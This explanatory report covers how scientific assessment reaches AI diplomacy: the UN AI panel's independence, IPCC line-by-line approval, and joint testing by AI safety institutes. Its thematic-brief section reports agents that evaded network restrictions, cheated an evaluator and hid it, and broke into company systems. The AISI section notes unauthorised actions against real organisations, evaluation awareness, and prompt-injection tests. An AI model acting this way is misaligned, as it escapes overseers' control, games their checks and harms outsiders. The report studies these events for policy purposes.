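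The critics point out that the report treats developers' self-assessment as a weakness, yet its own claims about capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers or groups close to them. They cite the estimate of how fast AI agents' time horizon doubles. This example only partly fits, because the estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates models.

Six consecutive entries in the reference list of the UN Panel's report are documents by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The report cites them to describe how developers have begun to hold back models that exceed their own risk thresholds. A company's policy document is the right source for what the policy is, but it is much weaker evidence that a model really was dangerous enough to exceed the threshold. The Panel could easily mark such sources with an asterisk, as the Safety Report does. Replacing the evidence would be harder,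 because the Panel's mandate does not let it produce its own.

**Priorities.** The critics say the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first without giving a reason, and covers present harms and inequality in much less depth. They note that this matches the research interests of some prominent panel members. The table of contents doesn't support this criticism very well. Three of the report's eight main findings cover capabilities that advance faster than anyone can measure or govern them, AI agents, and how few actors have trained frontier models. The other five cover unequal access and languages, the divide in influence over AI, the conditions for useful adoption, the erosion of a shared reality, and human rights.

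Other critics have noticed the same material. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, credits the Panel with addressing the concentration of power and criticizes the UN instead. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, is harsher, but he approves of a line on page 38 that attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions".

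The complaint applies more to the UN Panel's publicity than to its report. The central warning on the Panel's website is that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. The Panel has not explained why this warning was chosen over one about languages or children.

The critics would have preferred the report to build on rules already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's regulations on algorithms. They argue that by describing existing governance as inadequate, the Panel may push governments towards arbitrary measures, as when the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. This is their weakest point, because the withdrawal came before the report and so can only illustrate the danger. The Panel actually found little evidence on how well governance instruments work in practice, and anyone who disagrees would need to produce such evidence.

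The critics also want the Panel to publish records of its deliberations. This would let outsiders trace a sentence in a report back to the argument behind it, which they cannot do now. It could also expose members to pressure from their governments or employers, who would learn what each member had argued. The Panel could avoid this by publishing the arguments without names. The critics also propose that states and the UN pool donations, so that no donor's money supports a particular report, and separate the scientific work more clearly from the UN technology office.

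### Declarations of interest

The Panel can answer part of this criticism. Its members must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, according to the FAQ, and they have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The UN does not review or approve their findings. But a salary or a grant can influence people without anyone instructing them, and the promise does little to prevent that. The public also cannot see the disclosures.

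Tucker and colleagues compare the practice of other scientific bodies. With the EU's rule added, the differences look like this:

| Body | How it handles experts' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Publishes each expert's form in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | Discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| IPCC | Keeps the forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them |
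| EU scientific panel on AI | Expects experts to be independent of AI providers |
| UN Panel | Requires disclosure, but has published no forms |

Confidential forms are thus not unusual. But unlike with the UN Panel, outsiders know who checks the IPCC's forms. By early December 2026, the UN Panel did not appear to have published a conflict-of-interest policy or rules of procedure, or to have announced a committee that could ask a member to step aside from a topic.

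Bengio's British roles show why a published declaration of interests would help. In April 2025, the British government gave notice that it would award £720,000 without competition to Mila, the institute he founded, citing his position as chair of the Safety Report. According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a post in a personal newsletter, he also sits on the advisory board of a British funding programme that supports a project he leads. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly managed on its own, but asks who checks them in combination. These ties don't directly concern the UN Panel, but a declaration would let a delegate see them without having to find a newsletter.

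Ahmed (2026) made a more serious allegation on 25 September 2026, reporting in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it has assessed. No second outlet seems to have confirmed this, so it is not yet an established fact and needs following up. A person has a conflict of interest when an outside stake could influence their judgement, whether or not it does, so an organisation can acknowledge one without conceding that any finding changed.

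Even if Ahmed is right about the ties, they would amount to capture only if they changed a finding. It is also unclear what such donors would want. Some early investors in AI companies also fund research on the dangers of AI, and might welcome an alarming report about a company in which they own shares.

### The first thematic brief

The Panel can also publish thematic briefs between its annual reports, though these undergo less scientific scrutiny, according to Oweke. In July the members planned briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, among other subjects. The first brief, released in an unedited version on 21 September, instead dealt with an incident at OpenAI that summer. The Panel had reserved the right to respond to pressing issues, and this was one, but the choice strengthened the complaint about unexplained priorities.

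Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions and communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps. The UN Panel's page on its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, cites disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research as the evidence. The brief makes no recommendations and does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

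The UN Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is more dramatic. Its immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, but its graver concern is that the way developers now train agents can give them their own goals. It also says that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", a phrase that a delegate who reads only the press release will see without the evidence behind it.

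The critics from Umeå objected again in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). They argue that OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, left them few legitimate ways to reach it and enforced the limits badly. In their view, the system did what its developer built it to do, and calling the result misalignment shifts the blame from the company to the model. They would rather apply corporate liability law than rely on disputed forecasts of catastrophe.

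The brief anticipates part of this criticism, explaining that words such as "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. The critics reply that the brief does not keep to its own caution, since it also describes agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the good of the group. They have a point about the wording, but they treat it as settled that an agent's written reasoning reveals nothing about its aims, and researchers disagree about that. If the reasoning helps predict what an agent will do next, the way developers train such systems is a problem in its own right, even where the company is plainly at fault.

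The two accounts are compatible, because a company can be liable for a system that pursued goals nobody intended. But they lead negotiators towards different remedies: research and technical standards for misalignment, and courts and insurers for corporate misconduct. The brief discusses liability, including the difficulty of proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. If the donors' supposed ties were meant to protect OpenAI, they were ineffective, because the Panel issued an international warning about the company's failure in the week when world leaders met in New York.

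The brief's definition of loss of control may cause more trouble in a negotiation than its tone. The Panel uses the term for a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The Safety Report uses it only when a system is outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain control. An agent that ignores a stop command once in twenty attempts could meet the Panel's definition but would fall far short of the Safety Report's. Because Bengio leads both the Panel and the Safety Report, a delegate has good reason to assume that they use the term in the same way.

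## What happens when governments approve a scientific summary line by line?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) requires governments to agree to every sentence of its summary for policymakers. Governments can comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, and they have no formal say over the UN Panel's text. Several proposals for AI borrow from the IPCC's procedure or try to avoid its faults.

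### From outline to plenary

The IPCC's members are states, and the rules of the IPCC (2013) give them a role at almost every stage:

1. A meeting of experts drafts an outline. The member states then decide whether to have a report at all, and agree on its scope, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. An elected bureau of experts chooses among them and can add people from outside the lists.
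3. The authors write a first draft, and other experts review it, normally for eight weeks.
4. The authors revise the draft, and the co-chairs of the working group responsible for the volume prepare a first version of the summary. Experts and governments comment on both for at least eight weeks.
5. The authors produce final drafts, and governments send written comments on the summary.
6. Delegates and authors meet in a plenary session and go through the summary line by line. The delegates also accept the full report.

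Delegates approve the summary, which means that they have discussed and agreed on each line, according to a factsheet by the IPCC (2024). They only accept the underlying chapters, confirming that these give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. The printed chapters are marked "not approved in detail". After acceptance, the authors may still change a chapter to make it consistent with the summary, but they must list the changes in writing.

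The written stages leave a good record. Reviewers sent 206,478 comments on the drafts of the Sixth Assessment Report, according to a second IPCC factsheet (2024). The authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers with the report. An outsider can therefore trace a sentence back to a government's request, which is impossible with the International AI Safety Report. But the two main reviews together take at least 14 weeks, longer than the UN Panel had for its whole first report.

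The last stage is much more hurried. Governments often receive the final draft of the summary a day or even an hour before the session opens, according to *Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the procedure. That leaves a small delegation almost no time to consult its experts.

Live Science's *How are IPCC reports written?* explains that during the plenary, the authors can veto any text they consider inaccurate. The written rules say only that the lead authors "should be consulted" on whether the summary matches the chapters. In either form, the veto protects the summary against false additions but doesn't stop a government from removing a true sentence. A sentence needs both support in the chapters and consensus among the delegates, so a single determined government can keep it out.

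### Fixed words for uncertainty

IPCC authors use two scales to say how sure they are. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, and reflects how strong the evidence is and how far it agrees. The likelihood scale gives a probability range, for findings where the evidence supports one:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
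| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so "likely" rules out only probabilities below 66%. In a negotiation, these definitions help authors refuse terms that are too strong. If a delegate wants "very likely" instead of "likely", the authors can check whether the evidence supports it. They can't reject a weaker term as unsupported, since anything "very likely" is also "likely". The same is true of replacing "most countries" with "some countries", since both may be true.

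Probabilities would be harder to give for AI. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found no good way to check estimates of catastrophic risk, because the catastrophes have not happened (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). Benchmark scores also do not translate directly into real-world risk, so modellers use expert judgement to link the two. A percentage produced this way could look more reliable than it is. The confidence scale would be easier to use for AI, because authors can describe how good the evidence is without assigning a probability to the event.

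### Berlin, April 2014

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's volume on mitigation (reducing greenhouse gas emissions). The summary condensed about 2,000 pages into roughly 30. The governments had a stake in the summary because they were preparing to negotiate a climate agreement in Paris the following year.

The moral philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalls in *At the IPCC* that the chair projected the draft onto a screen one sentence at a time, and delegates proposed amendments. Once nobody objected, the chair brought down the gavel and the sentence turned green. Close to midnight on the fourth of five days, with three-quarters of the text still to agree, one delegation spent several minutes changing "peaking in the first half of the century" to "peaking before 2050".

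When the plenary could not agree on Broome's section, on ethics, its authors and delegates from a few dozen countries moved to a smaller room and spent three and a half days on one page. Some delegates sent photographs of the screen to their governments and took instructions by phone. The main dispute was over mentioning a "right to development", which developing countries wanted. One delegate told the authors privately that his delegation was close to deleting the entire section. The authors answered that they would then no longer be authors of the summary and could tell the press whatever they liked. Some short paragraphs survived. The authors' leverage came from the threat of publicity, which the rules of procedure do not mention.

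The draft sorted countries into four income groups, but the final summary dropped this classification. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, compared a leaked draft with the final summary and called this one of the most conspicuous cuts. According to RealClimate (2014), a blog by climate scientists, one of the missing figures showed that emissions had grown over the previous decade in upper-middle-income countries, such as China and Brazil, while they stagnated in high-income countries, such as Germany.

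A coalition led by Saudi Arabia insisted on deleting every figure that used the income groups. The authors offered to replace them with references to the same figures in the full report, but Saudi Arabia objected to those as well. The Netherlands then proposed a footnote recording its objection and listing the missing figures. Brazil suggested adding a note to the chapters themselves, saying income groups were not necessarily relevant to policymaking. Neither proposal was accepted, and the approved summary omits the figures and does not refer to any part of the report that mentions income groups. The meeting ended at 7.30 on Saturday morning, after a session that began at nine on Friday.

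The grouping mattered because the UN climate convention of 1992 puts its heaviest duties on a fixed list of developed countries. Grouping countries by income divides them differently and makes the growth in China's and Brazil's emissions stand out. A chart of emissions per person, or of all emissions since the industrial revolution, would have made rich countries look worse. In the journal *Science* that summer, two groups of the volume's authors, one led by David Victor and the other by Navroz Dubash, analysed the dispute and the politics of presenting data. The bias of any single chart is a reason to print a second one beside it, but it does not justify removing the references.

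Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, shared the main responsibility for the section on international cooperation. His team finished a draft on Monday, but the plenary didn't reach it until about ten on Friday night. It then gave a small group two hours to find a version everyone could accept. Stavins reports in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014) that the group deleted almost 75% of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples. In some cases, one or two countries were enough to get a sentence removed.

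Several of the delegates, perhaps most, introduced themselves as negotiators in the UN climate talks. They were judging a review of research on their own negotiations, which Stavins calls an "irreconcilable conflict of interest". He does not blame any particular country, because nearly all behaved the same way, and he thinks the delegates were doing their jobs. The co-chairs replied in a letter, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014), that his questions were relevant and important.

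The Berlin session comes closer to capture, in the sense used earlier, than anything yet documented for the AI panels. The drafts show what changed, and governments selected the evidence that appeared in the summary. Stavins reports that delegates openly worked to suppress text that might weaken their negotiating positions. His is the account of one disappointed author, but Broome, who worked on a different section, gives a similar one.

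The governments did not change the 16 chapters or the Technical Summary, a longer summary that the authors control, so both still contain the income figures. Broome considers the Technical Summary the more reliable of the two summaries, though he admits that its name puts people off. A negotiator who knew where to look could still find everything that was deleted in Berlin. For everyone else, the deleted references mattered almost as much as the deleted figures, because without them the approved summary gave no sign that there was something to look up. A rule requiring a reference in place of every deleted figure would have prevented much of the damage, with little disadvantage to the governments.

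Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the volume's co-chairs, disagreed that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers. He regretted the lack of agreement on how to evaluate past climate policies but maintained that the approved text was firmly based on science. In the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), he attributes the problem mainly to the mixing of facts and values, and only secondarily to the procedure. He and his colleague Jan Minx proposed that scientists act as mapmakers who show the routes to different climate goals and leave governments to navigate. This is hard in practice, because governments can remove parts of the map, as they did with the income figures.

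### Does approval bias the science?

A similar dispute to the one in Berlin arose during the approval of the most recent synthesis report. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Finland wanted the summary to say that fossil fuels are the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia resisted and the line did not appear. Such anecdotes cannot show how often governments succeed in changing the text, or whether they also influence it before the approval stage.

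Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, looked for government influence in the written comments on the 2022 summary on mitigation. The summary's authors were more likely to accept a government's comment if they worked in that government's country. This held for both additions and deletions, and the resulting changes were often substantial.

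Crippa and Bayer point to career incentives rather than direct pressure as the explanation, since authors employed by their governments did not favour their own country's comments. Governments fund research and fill prestigious posts, so academics have reasons to stay on good terms with them. In a survey of 225 IPCC authors, almost two-thirds named greater visibility as an expert among their main reasons for taking part, and 26% mentioned future academic or political appointments.

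In an experiment in the same survey, however, Crippa and Bayer asked authors to judge comments, randomly varying which government each came from, and found no favouritism. They think this is because the experiment left out two features of the real process: authors normally decide in teams, and they can justify a decision by referring to the full report. That may be right, but a simpler possible explanation is that a government may consult the same national experts who write the report, so its comments would suit the authors better on their merits. The finding from the real comments is a correlation and cannot rule this out.

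If the bias is real, it favours countries with many scientists among the authors. An AI assessment would be especially exposed to it, because a few countries employ most of the people who know how the leading models work.

The IPCC may also understate danger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson and colleagues) reports the view that governments with an interest in low estimates have pressured the consensus, and that IPCC reports have historically understated the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of projections. The workshop did not test this claim. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) suggests that understatement could also happen without political pressure. People agree most easily on numerical estimates of expected outcomes, so a body that seeks consensus may leave out extreme possibilities.

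Broome supports this second explanation. His working group dealt with 38,000 comments on its drafts, and he handled about 600 of them himself. He says that aiming for the broadest possible consensus made the authors conservative in the full report too, long before any delegate saw the final summary. So keeping governments out of the drafting would not solve the problem. This conservatism would matter a great deal for AI, because researchers disagree most about the extreme risks.

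### Why let governments approve the text at all?

The IPCC says that the people who will use a report should talk to those who write it, and that the users' endorsement gives the report authority. It also says that approval makes the statements as direct and clear as possible. But in Broome's experience, the delegates made the text vaguer in many places.

The case that approval gives a summary authority is stronger. A government that has agreed to a sentence finds it hard to dismiss it later as the opinion of a few academics. Bommasani describes the approved summary as having a "perceived binding force", because governments are not supposed to reopen its content in the climate talks. Even Stavins, in *The IPCC at a Crossroads*, accepts that international negotiators treat the IPCC's reports as the definitive source on climate change.

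This authority is also why delegates argue over minor wording late into the night. They expect other governments to quote the summary back at them. If it had no force in the negotiations, Saudi Arabia's delegates would have had little reason to stay up until morning to change it. A procedure that avoided these disputes would probably also leave the approval with no value in the negotiations.

Approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute a finding, but it does not oblige the government to act on it. The United States helped to approve IPCC summaries for decades and still left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

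Member states can also exert influence through the schedule. In 2024 and 2025, they repeatedly failed to agree on when to publish the main volumes of the next assessment. Many wanted them in time for the UN's 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others, including India and Saudi Arabia, wanted more time. A one-year delay could keep the findings out of that review even if the text stayed the same.

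### Designs for AI

An AI assessment cannot run on a cycle of six or seven years. Most proposals are therefore designed to keep some of the commitment that approval creates without requiring everyone to agree.

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) proposed separate scientific and political tracks. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, wanted a council of states that could approve or amend the text by a two-thirds majority. Bommasani would give the task of finding consensus to NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. The workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe discussed a body that would combine the results of independent risk models. The proposals differ mainly in what they give up:

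| Design | Speed | Scientific credibility | Government commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC procedure | Years | High for the chapters, lower for the summary | Strong, since every member can block |
| Separate tracks | Fast on the scientific side | High, if the tracks stay separate | Only to the political text |
| Council (Morse and colleagues) | One year | Depends on how often the council amends | Moderate, weak among outvoted states |
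| NeurIPS (Bommasani) | Possibly yearly | High among researchers, but industry funds the conference | None |
| Combined risk models (Jackson and colleagues) | As new evidence requires | Depends on insulation from developers | Undecided |

The council is the most detailed proposal. The General Assembly would elect 40 states to it for three-year terms. A committee of 15 to 20 independent experts would write an annual report, and its wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. Any council member could add a dissenting footnote.

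If this two-thirds rule had applied in Berlin, the coalition against the income figures would have needed 27 of 40 votes to delete them. Without those votes, it could only have printed its objection in a footnote, and readers would have seen both the figures and the disagreement. That is a clear improvement over the IPCC's process. But the rule also applies to the report as a whole, so if all 40 states voted, 14 could block approval of a report they disliked.

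The proposal also lacks the veto that IPCC authors have. A two-thirds majority can overrule the experts, so 27 states could in principle insert a sentence that the evidence contradicts. Morse and colleagues presumably see this as unlikely. A majority that large would be hard to assemble for an obvious falsehood, but easier for a convenient exaggeration, for example about how much AI will help poor countries develop. Letting the experts reject any amendment that contradicts their evidence would fix this.

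Voting also weakens commitment, because a government can disown a result much more easily if it was outvoted than if it consented. The United States and China have most of the leading developers but would hold at most two of the 40 seats. Morse and colleagues recommend a custom of always electing the leading AI countries, which would give them a say but no veto. The General Assembly did not adopt the council, and the UN Panel works without one.

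With separate tracks, scientists could publish an alarming result without asking 190 governments, and delegates could negotiate their own text without rewriting the science. Governments would approve only the political text and could still leave an unwelcome finding out of it, much as they did in Berlin. But the scientific report would have its own readers and publicity, rather than being a 2,000-page volume behind an official summary.

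Bommasani's plan involves governments least. The paper suggests starting at NeurIPS, which drew over 16,000 people in 2024, with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after. The aim would be to agree on fairly narrow questions, such as which evaluations are trustworthy enough to use in a law, or whether the computing power used to train a model is a good measure of its risk. A diplomat could also learn from a survey what share of researchers holds a view, which the UN Panel's report does not provide. Bommasani draws on the history of the IPCC, where governments nominate authors, set the scope and approve the summary, but the proposed pilots include none of these steps, so no government would have agreed to anything.

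The workshop's participants liked the idea of an IPCC-style body that compares several independent risk models. An answer deserves more trust when models with different assumptions agree on it, and when they disagree, the assumptions behind the gap are worth investigating. Jackson and colleagues also favour updating the models whenever the evidence changes, such as when a much more capable system is released, instead of only on fixed dates.

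They warn, however, that AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to present their systems' risks as low. In Berlin, governments with a stake in the findings could delete them only from the summary, and the evidence remained in the chapters. A developer that controls access to its model can also keep a result out of the chapters.

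## What do government AI safety institutes pass on to diplomats?

An AI safety institute can test a company's model itself, so its government doesn't have to rely on results that the company selected. The institutes mostly pass their findings to developers, security agencies and other testers. Some findings reach diplomats indirectly, for example through the International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat works mainly from the UK institute in London. But no public record shows an institute's test result reaching a negotiation directly.

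### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published the results of its tests of how well Claude Mythos Preview could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April, and the testers had received it before its release.

Developers grant such access voluntarily. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* does not give the terms agreed with Anthropic, but American agreements suggest what such terms can cover. In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, these allow testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with reduced safeguards or none. With safeguards in place,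 a model might refuse a dangerous task, and testers would not learn whether it could do it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the British testers also switch off some safety filters and give models access to the open internet.

The Mythos evaluation had two parts. The first consisted of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. The second part simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which UK AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

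Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it access to the network. It could not say whether well-defended systems were at risk.

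The UK's AI Security Institute also gives its test findings to the developer, which uses them to strengthen its safeguards, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The institute reports accidents too. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation and found that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Six days later, the institute informed OpenAI, whose model GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in 2 of the 19 events. The other 17 involved another developer's models.

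Soon after the Mythos results came out, Liz Kendall, a secretary of state, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, urged company boards in an open letter to prioritise cybersecurity, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The letter repeated earlier appeals, so the tests may have influenced its timing more than its content. UK AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which turns such findings into advice for businesses. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser when the institute published its first public review of test results, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

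The results are much harder to follow abroad. In a later analysis, UK AISI wrote that April's jump in cyber capabilities had prompted international warnings. In May, it agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. Neither step was a negotiation between states over a text. British officials may have briefed foreign delegations in confidence, but nothing published shows that they did.

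Negotiators could use one finding from the later analysis more easily than the Mythos scores. GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026 that anyone can download, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from about four months earlier. A government that relies on developers to restrict access to a dangerous model would therefore have little time before a similar ability became available without the same safeguards.

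### An international network

The institutes began working together formally in November 2024, when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco. Its ten members, which do not include China or India, are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The international network of AI safety institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after talks in San Diego in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The narrower focus probably makes cooperation easier,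 because governments can agree on how to measure a model's abilities without agreeing on how dangerous they are. But shared methods do not settle which risks are serious enough to act on, which diplomats also have to decide.

### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint testing exercises, all before its change of name:

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 | Three public benchmarks |
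| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | 10 | 6,000 translated prompts and 130,800 cyber test runs |
| July 2025 | Two agents, two automated judges and two models for cyber tasks, all unnamed | 9 | 156 tasks per language and 119 cyber tasks |

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model and got different results. On a benchmark of school mathematics, Singapore measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams compared their code and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted the model's answers and how long they allowed those answers to be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

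On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the same model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. The American testers had given the model more detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), and no single error explained the gap. If a treaty set a limit of 80 on this test, the model would exceed it in Washington but not in London or Singapore. A treaty would therefore have to specify the test procedure as well as the limit.

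The second exercise tested whether safeguards work equally well across languages. Automated graders gave fairly similar results for most languages, but human reviewers found errors, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against treating the results as a judgement on whether a model is safe or fit for release. Its introduction mentions "over 130,000 cybersecurity related prompts", but a footnote explains that these were 13,000 prompts, each run ten times. A diplomat who quoted only the introduction would overstate the number of distinct prompts tenfold.

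In the third exercise, Singapore led tests of agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests. An agent might have to refuse to obtain a fake passport or ignore a malicious instruction hidden in a file. One agent passed 46% of its tasks on average and the other 23%. The best results on the conversational tasks in the previous exercise were about 99%.

An agent could fail by doing harm, by refusing a harmless request, or in some cases by being unable to use its tools properly, so a pass rate of 46% does not mean that the agent did harm in the other 54% of cases. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Each result came from a single run. Some agents realised they were in a simulation, in at least seven cases in English, which is a mild form of evaluation awareness.

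In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had two other language models judge the agents' behaviour and human reviewers check the judgments. One model disagreed with the reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, mostly because the models were too lenient. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The cybersecurity testers also looked at how many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) to allow a model. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in the network attack simulation. The tasks were different and Mythos Preview was far more capable, but a tester who had kept to the 2025 limit would have badly underestimated it.

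A finding can easily change even between two documents about the same test. Seah and colleagues found that Model E performed worse when the testers made its output more random, while Model F was hardly affected. The official summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, mistakenly reverses the two models. This is distortion in the sense used earlier, but nobody benefited from it, since the models were anonymous. The anonymity also prevents delegates from connecting any of the results to a product on the market.

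### Who runs the tests

A country that takes part in a joint test may still be unable to repeat it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined every member's role in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no documented model runs in any exercise.

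Kenya, the network's only African member, wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, translated material into Kiswahili and helped with the cybersecurity analysis. But Singapore ran the tasks and designed the scoring, and its automated judges were among the least reliable in Kiswahili. The evidence about fraud risks is therefore in one sense Kenya's own, but Kenya may not be able to check it again when a new model appears. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that published reports may leave out some of the participants' work, and that Kenya and Canada may have chosen their roles. Canada's position also shows that national wealth alone does not explain who runs the models.

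The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the testers used an American version of one cyber benchmark. Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise.

### What the joint tests led to

The network wanted its first exercise to inform discussion at the Paris summit, and it published the second in Paris in February 2025. There is no sign that either affected the summit declaration. Their documented effects are on testing. After the first exercise, for example, the teams agreed on a common way of prompting models for the cyber tests, which saved time in the second exercise.

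The network's later work has also been mainly for testers. In February 2026, before the New Delhi summit, it published a list of points its members agreed on. Evaluators should say what a test is for, report uncertainty, and make their main findings understandable to policymakers, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members had not agreed on how much to reveal about methods that others could use to reproduce a dangerous ability.

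In July 2026, the network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guide, for independent evaluators outside government. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also summarises members' answers to the open questions. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except for material such as weapons-related test data or ways around safeguards. The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step.

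That advice would be a good starting point for tests meant to help negotiators. The joint exercises answered questions about methods, and none was designed around a decision that delegations had to make. Before talks on incident reporting, for example, institutes could test whether they would all classify the same agent's behaviour as a serious incident. If they disagreed, the negotiators would know before adopting their definition that it was too vague.

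### Security, trade and standards

An institute's position in government influences what it tests and whom it tells. Testers with a security mandate work closely with officials who can respond to an attack, but they may have to keep their most useful results secret. A standards body can share its methods widely, but those methods alone don't show whether a particular model is dangerous. Testers in a trade ministry work close to officials who promote national companies or restrict their exports, so foreign governments may wonder whose interests a warning serves.

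All three concerns apply to CAISI, which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025 and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. By May 2026, CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and President Trump's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A month later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. So a foreign diplomat who receives a warning from CAISI has reason to ask whether it is a scientific finding or the first step towards a trade restriction.

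Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, moved the lead on early access to AI models from NIST, the standards agency, to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. NIST now has only a consultative role. Under the order's voluntary framework, developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The government uses a classified process to decide which models are covered.

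Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not mention testing directly. It does not say what officials should find out during the 30 days, beyond whether a model is covered. It is also unclear whether the framework will connect to CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them. If security agencies keep the results to themselves, American negotiators may be better informed than before while their foreign counterparts learn less. CAISI's agreements with developers remain in place, so the order does not by itself end the centre's testing.

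### When the White House stepped in

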